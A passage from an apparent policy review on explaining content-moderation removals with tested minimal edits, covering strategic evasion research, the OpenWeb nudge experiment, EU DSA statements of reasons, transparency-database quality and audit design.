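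Their own method has limits, however. They prove that withholding more examples never increases the temptation for one simple type of linear model, when people start with no preference among the possible models and the data cover every direction evenly. If any one of these conditions is missing, the guarantee can fail. In one constructed case, π stays at one third or more no matter how many examples the organisation withholds.

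In experiments, up to 75 percent of the examples were withheld, starting with those nearest the boundary. For a linear model of credit card defaults, most of the benefit came from withholding the first few. For small neural networks trained on the public credit dataset GiveMeSomeCredit, withholding helped when applicants didn't know the training settings, but π remained very high for some pairs when they did. Withholding also affected some groups more than others, because people near the boundary lose the examples most like themselves.

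Margin-distancing can't hide everything from a poster either, because the removal itself reveals the decision on x. But it suggests a compromise in which the poster is shown an edit well inside the allowed region. If the threshold is 0.5, a version that scores 0.1 reveals much less about the boundary than one that scores 0.44. It is also more likely to still be allowed after a small update to the model. The drawback is that the poster has to give up more of the original wording, and an auditor learns less from the edit.

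### When secrecy hurts the decision-maker

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that keeping a classifier secret can backfire. They consider a firm that expects gaming and raises its threshold to compensate, so that qualified applicants also have to adjust their profiles to pass. If the firm keeps the threshold secret, applicants guess it from the results of people they know, and some qualified applicants guess wrong.

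Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the firm's error rate when applicants have to guess, minus its error rate when they know the classifier. Under their assumptions, everyone whose result depends on secrecy would pass with full knowledge and fails without it. The price therefore comes down to

price of opacity = share of qualified people whom secrecy keeps out − share of unqualified people whom secrecy keeps out

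As an invented example from moderation, suppose a platform sets a strict threshold because it expects posters to tone down their language. If secrecy causes 50 more harmless posts in every 1,000 posts to be wrongly removed and stops 20 more harmful ones, the error rate rises by 3 percentage points. If it stops 80 more harmful ones instead, the error rate falls by 3 points. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors.

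They tested the idea on simulated data and on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a platform where people lend to each other. In the simulation, the loss from secrecy was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results, and it levelled off at about 30 as they saw more. On the Prosper data it started at about 9 points and fell only to about 4 when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. When applicants had few results to learn from, secrecy led the firm to reject roughly half of the qualified people it would otherwise have approved. Applicants with few connections on the platform fared worst.

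The Prosper labels came from the platform's own risk scores, so the experiment doesn't show who repaid. A bigger problem for moderation is that a stricter threshold works only if gaming it is hard. A bank can demand a longer credit history because an unqualified applicant can't easily fake one. Disguising a word takes a poster almost no effort, so a stricter threshold may catch more honest posters without stopping the dishonest ones. The result is a good argument against combining secrecy with a strict threshold, but it doesn't prove that a platform should publish its boundary.

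*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a classifier that changes over time. Applicants can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, where each version counts γ times as much as the one after it. Secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, or in other cases by the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. These are worst-case results, and they assume that some classifier could get every case right. A platform that updates its moderation model often might still have this problem, since its posters would be adapting to rules it no longer uses.

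### What commenters did at OpenWeb

The theories treat the number of evaders as given. One of the few large sources of evidence on that number is an experiment by OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites. The experiment used scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API. According to OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020), it ran from May to July 2020 and covered about 400,000 comments by 50,000 users on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek.

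Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions* describes a test in which half of the traffic went to a test group. When the system flagged a comment in this group as risky, the user saw a message asking them to take another look, and could edit the comment or post it anyway. The user got one such chance per comment. Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to "Nudges"* reports that in January 2021 OpenWeb showed the message for 1.9 million comments on 41 publishers' sites.

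| What users did after the message | 2020 experiment | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the comment | 34% | 33% |
| Posted it unchanged | 36% | 30% |
| Reposted it to test the system | 18% | 16% |
| Left | 12% | 21% |

OpenWeb staff then read several hundred of the edited comments from the 2020 experiment. Jigsaw reports that 44.7 percent of the users who edited removed or replaced the offensive words, and 7.6 percent rewrote the whole comment. Inquirer Technology's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* (2020) adds that 25.8 percent tried to trick the algorithm. The article doesn't make clear what this is a percentage of, but it is probably the edits. If it were a percentage of everyone who saw the message, three quarters of the editors would have tried to trick the algorithm, which is impossible because more than half fixed or rewrote their comments.

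On this reading, for every 100 users who saw the message, about 18 really tried to fix the comment and nine tried to disguise it. On Twitter, Katsaros and colleagues found that 18 percent of revisions disguised a profane word, or 27 percent if abbreviated profanity also counts. The results from the two platforms are roughly similar, which makes the figure more believable, although both companies were studying their own products.

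OpenWeb sells the software it was testing, and it began rolling the feature out to its whole network based on the results. It reports no margins of error, and it kept adjusting the messages while the experiment ran. It says 54 percent of the edits made a comment "immediately permissible", meaning the system published it or sent it to a moderator instead of rejecting it. This figure would include any edits that tricked the system.

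The message never showed a suggested edit, so these users had to think of their own changes. A tested edit could have helped both users who wanted to follow the rules and those who wanted to evade them, and the experiment can't show which group would have gained more.

Rewording a comment has also become much easier since 2020, because a language model can produce dozens of versions in seconds. This lowers the search effort s for everyone, whether or not the platform publishes anything. A determined evader now mainly lacks information about which versions pass. A minimal edit reveals one of them without any searching, while limits on attempts make it harder to find others. An up-to-date version of the OpenWeb experiment would need to let some users write with a language model and compare them with users who write unaided.

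### Corrections against evasions

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and tells the posters only which rule they broke. For another 1,000 similar posts, it also shows an edit. The numbers are invented:

| | Rule only | Rule and edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts that comply | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Reposts that evade the model | 40 | 80 | +40 |

If one correction does as much good as one evasion does harm, the edits are worthwhile, with a net gain equal to 60 corrections. But evading posts may reach more people, for example because abusive posts attract replies or the posters have more followers. If a complying repost reaches 50 readers and an evading one reaches 200, the edits add 5,000 views of acceptable posts and 8,000 views of harmful ones, and the platform would have done better not to show the edits.

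Showing the edits leads to 2.5 extra corrections for each extra evasion, so it does more harm than good if each evading post reaches more than 2.5 times as many readers as each complying one. This assumes that a view of a harmful post does as much harm as a view of an acceptable post does good. If it does twice as much, the threshold falls to 1.25 times. At OpenWeb, users made about two genuine fixes for each attempted trick. If showing an edit increased both in the same proportion, and every trick worked, the threshold there would be two times, again assuming equal harm and good per view.

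An average can hide a single post that causes most of the harm. If 39 of the 40 extra evading posts reach 50 readers each and the last one reaches 10,000, the total is nearly 12,000 harmful views. A platform could limit how far a repost spreads until a moderator has compared it with the rule. That takes much less work than checking every repost, because most never reach the limit.

### Limits, delays and restricted access

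The most common safeguard is a limit on attempts. OpenWeb gave users one chance per comment to deter them from gaming the system, and let publishers suspend users who kept trying to post a rejected comment. Even so, 18 percent of users reposted their comments to test the system. The experiment doesn't show what effect the limit had, because no group got more chances.

Limits on attempts work less well against people who cooperate, because a group of 1,000 people gets 1,000 attempts even if each person is allowed only one. In simulations for *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), people pooled the decisions they had received, and within 100 decisions a fixed classifier was no more accurate than if its owner had published it. A moderation model for text is far more complex than the small decision trees in that experiment, so learning it would probably take many more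 decisions.

The same experiment suggests choosing at random between several classifiers, so that posters can't know which one they will face. But the platform would then sometimes remove a post and allow an identical one, and it couldn't promise a poster that a tested edit would pass next time.

Delays have a similar weakness. ADL's *Posting Content and Comments*, a design guide from the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and hate, recommends limiting attempts and making users wait before they try again. It gives no figures on whether either measure works. With a ten-minute wait between attempts, trying 20 versions from one account takes more than three hours, but someone with 20 accounts doesn't have to wait. An honest poster who made one mistake may miss the conversation. A delay that starts only after the second or third failed attempt would spare most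 of these people.

Showing only complying edits is more promising because it gives honest posters usable wording but gives dishonest posters wording that removes the point of their post. This safeguard depends on checking each edit accurately against the rule. Even with perfect checks, a poster who learns that deleting "get lost" would have saved the comment also learns that the phrase mattered, and can try to disguise it. Evasion then takes more effort than copying a ready-made edit but less than trial and error.

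Reddit's Post Guidance offers some indirect evidence on whether suggested edits help posters evade rules, since it tells users how to satisfy a rule without showing them how to evade it. In communities that already relied heavily on AutoModerator, human moderators removed 8 percent more posts from users with guidance (p = 0.03). Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that bad-faith users may have learned to skirt the rules that Post Guidance shared with AutoModerator. The study compared 13 outcomes across several types of community and user, so a single result with this p-value could easily be due to chance.

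The strictest safeguard is to give edits only to auditors. Auditors could still find biased removals and missed violations, and publish counts without the edited texts. Evading edits should be restricted this way in any case, at least until engineers have fixed the weakness. But if only auditors see the complying edits too, people whose posts the platform removed can't tell whether the decision rested on an insult or on the name of their ethnic group, which the explanation was supposed to show them. A platform could reduce this loss by giving the edit to the moderator who handles the appeal, who could then explain the decision in words.

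### How much to keep secret

A platform can also disclose only part of the information. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a system that chooses both its classifier and how much to reveal about it. They note that transparency can benefit the system, but that full disclosure isn't always the best strategy. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a method that releases information gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass but unqualified people don't learn enough to cheat. A platform could similarly cite the rule first, then mark the words that mattered, and show a complying edit only if the poster's next attempt genuinely tries to correct the post but fails.

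The case for keeping explanations secret is strongest against large, organised operations, which gain most from each working evasion because they can reuse it thousands of times. EU law exempts deceptive bulk commercial content from the duty to give reasons. But organised evaders can also do without explanations most easily, because they can pool results, open more accounts and test many versions automatically. Secrecy works better against lone, casual evaders, who may give up after one failure.

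Withholding the edits also hurts honest posters who have nobody to ask. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes trust, and it also keeps outsiders from giving platforms useful feedback on their mistakes. If someone has had a single comment removed and has no history of evasion, showing them an edit that brings the comment well within the rules reveals little that an organised group couldn't discover. A platform could withhold edits from accounts that have already disguised a violation, and for posts that match a known campaign.

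## What legal statements of reasons and transparency reports have shown

Since 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to give reasons for their moderation decisions and to file a copy in a public database. It doesn't require them to show posters a minimal edit. Researchers have examined more than two billion of these filings, and their findings suggest what platforms would write if they had to publish minimal edits, and how much of it outsiders could check.

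### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the DSA applies when a platform restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's own terms. The platform may have removed or demoted a post, suspended an account or stopped payments. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, list what the statement of reasons must at least contain:

- the restriction, where it applies and for how long
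- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report
- whether the platform used automated tools to find the content or to decide on it
- the law or the clause of the terms that the content broke, and why it broke it
- how the user can contest the decision

The reasons platforms give must be as "precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that this standard has no benchmark, so each platform decides for itself how much detail is enough.

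A minimal edit wouldn't satisfy Article 17 on its own. If a platform removes "You people ruin every thread, get lost", it has to name the rule against insults and explain why the comment breaks it. Telling the poster that the comment would have stayed up without "get lost" shows what the decision depended on, but not why those words count as an insult. The edit could still make a vague statement of reasons more specific.

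The duty to give a statement of reasons doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam spread through bots or fake accounts. This exception is narrow, so a person who disguises an insult by replacing a letter with a zero is still entitled to a statement, even if the platform suspects that they will use it to evade the filter. The platform could leave out a suggested edit, because Article 17 doesn't require one.

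Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the platform, which must involve a human in handling the complaint. They can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body or to court.

### A court ruling on "what if" explanations

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit-scoring case, gave counterfactual explanations some legal support. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

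The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position "a genuine right to an explanation". That right was still disputed when Wachter and colleagues made their proposal. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

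The Court then considered counterfactual explanations, which tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It said the Austrian court could find such an explanation sufficient for profiling like that in the case. It did not require companies to use one, and it left the final assessment to the national court.

The words "actually applied" matter when a language model proposes edits to explain its own decisions. When researchers asked models for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, most of the proposed changes didn't reverse it. Such an edit describes a procedure the model didn't follow, so it would probably fail the Court's test unless the platform had rerun the model on the edited text.

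It is less clear whether the ruling applies to content moderation. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on the person. It would not cover a removal that a moderator has properly reviewed, and it might not cover the automatic removal of one comment, since the poster loses little. It is much more likely to cover an automatic ban on an account that someone earns a living from. The Court also referred to varying a person's data but didn't consider whether this includes changing the wording of a post.

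The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. The guidelines state that a recommender system's choice of what to show a user may count as a "decision" under the GDPR, notably if it can have serious consequences. This passage is about the people who see content, not those who post it. But platforms demote posts through the same ranking systems, so a poster whose audience disappears could make a similar argument. The guidelines are the board's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

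The Court of Justice stresses in its press release that a company must give any of this information it considers a trade secret to the competent data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A platform that falls under the ruling therefore can't refuse every explanation with the common objection that its moderation model is confidential.

### What platforms write in the public record

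Platforms must also send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements by mid-November 2026. The entries describe each decision but don't include the post, so nobody can use them to test whether an edit to the post would change the decision.

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8 percent of these decisions on their own terms and 0.2 percent on the law. The database form had 33 fields about the decision, but only eight were always mandatory. Only one mandatory field, for the facts behind the decision, took free text. The form had no field for how to contest the decision, although the statement sent to the user must include this.

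Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asked what a reader could learn from the current form, which has 35 fields. Brandes drew up ten questions that a record of a decision should answer. The form can answer four of them fully:

| Coverage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Full | What material was the decision based on? Who decided? Which rule applied, and how? What was the outcome, and where and how long does it hold? |
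| Partial | What was the allegation, and who made it? What does the outcome not establish? |
| None | Why was the matter unsettled? What does the outcome depend on? Can someone re-derive the decision? How can someone challenge it? |

A tested edit would help answer two of the unanswered questions. It shows something the outcome depends on, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

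Brandes looked at 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or the category, described the process, or named no rule. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked an explanation. The exception was a statement about a browser extension, which the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use.

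One statement came close to a counterfactual explanation: a rental platform told a host that they could offer short stays again if they updated their registration information. The host could see exactly what to change because the rule had a clear condition. A rule against insults has no such condition, so a platform would have to search for an edit and test it.

These results are preliminary and do not measure the whole database. Twenty-three of the statements came from a single day, and small marketplaces counted as much as Reddit. Even in a random sample of 25, a count of 18 would be consistent with a true share of about 52 to 86 percent. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes, who had also written the questions, checked the grades without a second human coder. Brandes also raised two of the form's grades from partial to full, one before the statements were graded and one after,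 which increased the number of full answers from two to four.

Brandes points out that platforms can fill in a required field without providing the required information. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the mandatory field for the facts. Another explained that its team didn't know when the content had been posted, so it had copied in the date of the decision to get the form to go through.

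Brandes showed the same problem with 164 deliberately damaged records in a different format. A standard automatic check caught all 51 records with a missing mandatory field but none of the 113 with other defects, such as blank answers or contradictory details. Stricter checks caught these too. But a false account of a decision, which Brandes wrote to be complete and consistent, passed every check.

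### Categories that hide the reason

Each statement must also name a category of violation. The broadest one covers any breach of the platform's terms that doesn't fit elsewhere. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) compared how often eight large social media platforms used it in the database's first 100 days and about a year later. The average across platforms barely changed, falling from 42.68 to 41.04 percent.

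Platforms may choose the catch-all category because it reveals little, but Ranucci and colleagues show that the form's design is also part of the reason. The catch-all has subcategories such as nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which overlap with specific categories such as the protection of minors and unsafe products. A platform that removes a prohibited product can therefore truthfully choose either category.

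Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 online services into the categories. The model chose the catch-all for 21.4 percent of its labels, more than any other category, even though it had no legal reason to be vague. This is weak evidence, because a human annotator agreed with only about 30 percent of the model's specific labels and 12 percent of its catch-all labels, but the overlap can also be seen in the form itself.

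The paper also wrongly describes the 99.8 percent figure from Kaushal and colleagues as the share of statements that use the catch-all category. The figure is the share of statements based on a platform's own terms, which can still name a specific category, such as scams.

Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from March to October 2024, looking for changes in the number and speed of moderation actions around the European Parliament election in June. They found no meaningful change in the database, although several platforms had described special election measures in their official risk assessments. Vague categories limited what the researchers could find out about the election.

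LinkedIn was the clearest exception. On 11 September 2024 it acted against an unusually large number of comments and labelled them election misinformation in its statements. Users had posted the comments in mid-July, about five weeks after the vote. The researchers could connect this jump to the election only because LinkedIn had used a specific label. Facebook's numbers also jumped, on 29 September, but its statements cited only a section of its terms so broad that it could have covered almost anything.

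The other platforms may still have taken preventive steps that didn't restrict anyone's content, or they may have hidden real changes behind broad labels. An auditor of published edits would have the same difficulty if platforms filed them under "other violation", because the meaning of a pattern, such as edits that delete the names of ethnic groups, depends on whether the rule covers hate speech or spam.

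Some entries were plainly wrong. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date was earlier than the posting date. They made up about 0.1 percent of that day's statements, but an analyst who selected cases by date could end up with a sample full of them. X reported that people had made almost all of its moderation decisions, yet it recorded no delay between posting and moderation. Tessa and colleagues consider this implausible because most of these decisions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to detect by hand.

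### Error rates in the first harmonised reports

Large platforms also publish summary reports twice a year. A common format has applied since 1 July 2025, and the first reports in that format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports with 630 million statements of reasons that those platforms filed for the same months.

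The reports give error rates for automated moderation. *Precision* is the share of the system's actions that were right, *recall* is the share of violations it caught, and *accuracy* is the share of all its decisions that were right. The last column of the table compares the number of actions the platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, first from the database and then from the reports.

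| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Actions in database / report (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 183.87 / 171.81 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 53.09 / 55.92 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.15 / 4.01 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 168.57 / 184.34 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.69 / 19.79 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 169.18 / 258.69 |
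| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | none / 20.87 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 0.17 / 29.95 |

Precision is the most useful figure for someone whose post was removed because, unlike Meta's figure of less than 0.1 percent of all content, it shows how often removals are wrong. By Meta's count, about 4 in every 100 automated actions on Facebook were mistakes. If that rate held for all 172 million actions in Facebook's report, about 7 million would have been mistakes in six months.

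Accuracy is much less informative. YouTube reports an accuracy of almost 99 percent but a recall of 0.0015, which means its system caught 1 or 2 of every 1,000 violations. Both figures can be true if about 1.1 percent of the content broke a rule, but then a system that never acted would also be almost 99 percent accurate. For ads, YouTube reports a recall of 0.9996. Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two recall figures are comparable, and the low one may reflect an unusual way of counting.

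Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. For any precision p and recall r, accuracy can't be lower than

1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1)

With p = 0.94 and r = 0.95, the minimum is about 0.90, but Snapchat reports 0.84. It may have taken the figures from different samples or made a mistake. A simple automatic check would have flagged the discrepancy before publication.

The platforms were also supposed to break down these rates by all 24 official EU languages. Only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. A country-wide average can hide mistakes in a minority language.

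For some platforms, the counts in the database and the transparency reports differ widely. YouTube reported about 176 times as many own-initiative actions as it recorded in the database, and Snapchat about 29 times as many. X reported almost 21 million such actions but filed no statements for them. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data whether these gaps come from errors, different counting methods or different readings of the law.

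These sources also don't establish how many decisions were automated. TikTok labelled 91 percent of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. In the database, Pinterest described 99 percent of its decisions as partly automated, but elsewhere it reported very high levels of full automation. A minimal edit explains a removal only if a model made the decision, so posters and auditors need accurate information about automation to interpret the edit.

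The European Commission discussed these problems with the largest platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026. According to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, the topics included category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports. The participants said they were willing to cooperate, but the Commission announced no new requirements.

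### Appeals and what they could add

The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026 that it had made a set of promises by Meta, including improvements to appeals, legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. The promises follow an investigation that began in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

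Most of the measures Meta has committed to in the EU concern reporting illegal content, but one helps people appeal when Meta removes or demotes their posts. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that they will get a text box to explain their appeal and can attach up to three files. A poster with a tested edit could include it in the text box, so the reviewer would know what to check.

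In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), Ströbele Romero (2026) objects that the commitments leave other problems unsolved, such as unjustified account bans. Minimal edits wouldn't solve that problem either if a ban is based on an account's whole history, because changing a single post wouldn't reverse the ban.

If the internal appeal fails, the user can turn to an out-of-court body. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers carried out, concludes that this system works but is still developing. It identifies five problem areas, including how platforms share case information with these bodies, tell users about them, and carry out their decisions.

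The Commission's summary doesn't give the share of disputes that users win, and that share would be hard to interpret. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so winning half of their disputes wouldn't mean that half of all removals were wrong. The share also depends on whether the platform sends the dispute body enough information to defend its decision.

The out-of-court bodies' rulings could be more useful for checking whether edited posts still break the rule. So far, a platform would be judging its own suggested edits. If it included the tested edit in the case file, the out-of-court body could rule on both the original post and the edited one. A few hundred such rulings would give auditors an independent sample for measuring how often a platform's edits comply, although disputed cases are probably harder than average.

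Platforms could also use an edit as a compromise on appeal, partly reversing a decision by restoring a text post without the words that broke the rule, if the poster agrees. Of the eight platforms whose reports Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Pinterest reported any partial reversals on appeal, in 0.5 percent of cases.

### What a published edit would have to record

The experience with statements of reasons suggests keeping two versions of each record, a full one for the poster and a reduced one for the public. For the example comment, they might look like this:

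| Field | Poster's copy | Public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, and why it applies | No insults; "get lost" tells other users to leave | No insults; dismissive phrase |
| Edit | "You people ruin every thread" | Two words deleted |
| Search | Closest of 60 versions tried, by words changed | Same |
| Rerun | Original removed in 10 of 10 runs, edit in 0 of 10 | Same |
| Model and policy | Model 4.1, policy of 3 November | Same |
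| Held constant | Thread and account history | Same |
| Check against the rule | A moderator found that the edit complies | Same |

These fields should be mandatory. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field blank in the statements that Tessa and colleagues studied. But if the law required an edit for every removal, platforms would probably file useless ones, as they did with "VIDE". A better rule would let them provide either a tested edit or a specific reason for not having one, such as "no valid edit in 60 attempts" or "decision about an account". The share of removals without an edit would also be informative.

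A platform should give the results of the rerun as numbers, because none of the 25 statements that Brandes read indicated whether anyone could re-derive the decision. Software can check numbers for contradictions, so it could reject an edit reported as valid if the model still removed the edited post in 10 of 10 runs. It could also have caught the impossible accuracy figure that Snapchat reported.

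The current form records whether a decision was automated, but not which system made it. Without the model's version and the exact policy text, an auditor who fails to reproduce a result a year later can't tell whether the original record was false or the model had only changed. Updates to Perspective API caused the same problem.

The rule needs its own field because an edit doesn't show which rule was applied. If deleting two words would change the decision, the platform could have been applying a rule against insults or a rule against spam, or it could have made a mistake. The platform should have to name the specific clause and explain how it applies to those words. The catch-all category should be available only when no other category fits, which first requires removing the overlaps that Ranucci and colleagues found.

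Even a complete and consistent record can be false, so someone outside the platform has to rerun a sample of its edits. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. After the platform has filed its edits, an auditor could pick a few hundred at random and test them on the stored model. If the platform had faked 5 percent of its edits, a sample of 100 would include at least one fake with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. The auditor would also need to sample removals from the platform's internal logs, because the platform could leave inconvenient cases out of the public record.

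Trujillo and colleagues suggest that the Commission should check reports automatically before publication and register a cryptographic hash of each file. The hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, changes if anyone alters them. The same method would stop a platform from quietly rewriting its edits after learning which ones an auditor had chosen.

### Costs and privacy

Facebook filed 184 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025, about a million a day. About three quarters of them concerned accounts, so a search for a minimal text edit would not apply. That leaves at most 250,000 a day, and some of those must concern images or videos. If each search took 20 model runs, Facebook would need about 5 million extra runs a day. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, or more than two billion a day, so this would add roughly 0.2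 percent to the work of a model that checks every item once. The searches would take more computing if they used a large language model that normally checks only difficult cases.

Human checks would take far more labor. Snapchat's moderators took about 18 seconds per post in the study by Calabrese and colleagues. At that speed, checking 250,000 edits a day against the rules would take 1,250 hours, a full working day for about 160 people. A platform could instead have people check the edits in appeals and a random sample of the rest, and label the others as unchecked. Smaller platforms that buy moderation from another company might need that company to run the search for them.

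Privacy is a better reason not to publish the edited text. The edited post is usually almost identical to the original, so anyone who saw the original or finds a copy could work out who wrote it. A single deleted word can also reveal the poster's religion or sexual orientation. The public copy should describe the edit only in general terms, such as "name of a religious group replaced". Even that could identify someone when the combination of language and category is rare, so in those cases the platform should publish only totals.

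An explanation sent to the poster can expose other people. In the "cowardly bot" case, Facebook enforced its rule only because the target of the insult had complained. Telling the poster that the comment would have stayed up without that complaint would have been accurate, but it would also have revealed who complained. Article 17 allows a platform to identify the person behind a report only where strictly necessary. An explanation that changes hidden inputs, such as user reports, would therefore often have to go to the appeal reviewer rather than the poster.

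Leaving the text out of the public copy also avoids giving evaders a list of wordings that pass moderation. But it makes the public record much less useful to researchers. They would see that a platform often deletes the names of religious groups, but not which names or in what sentences. To learn that, they would have to request the posts through the DSA's slow procedure for vetted researchers.
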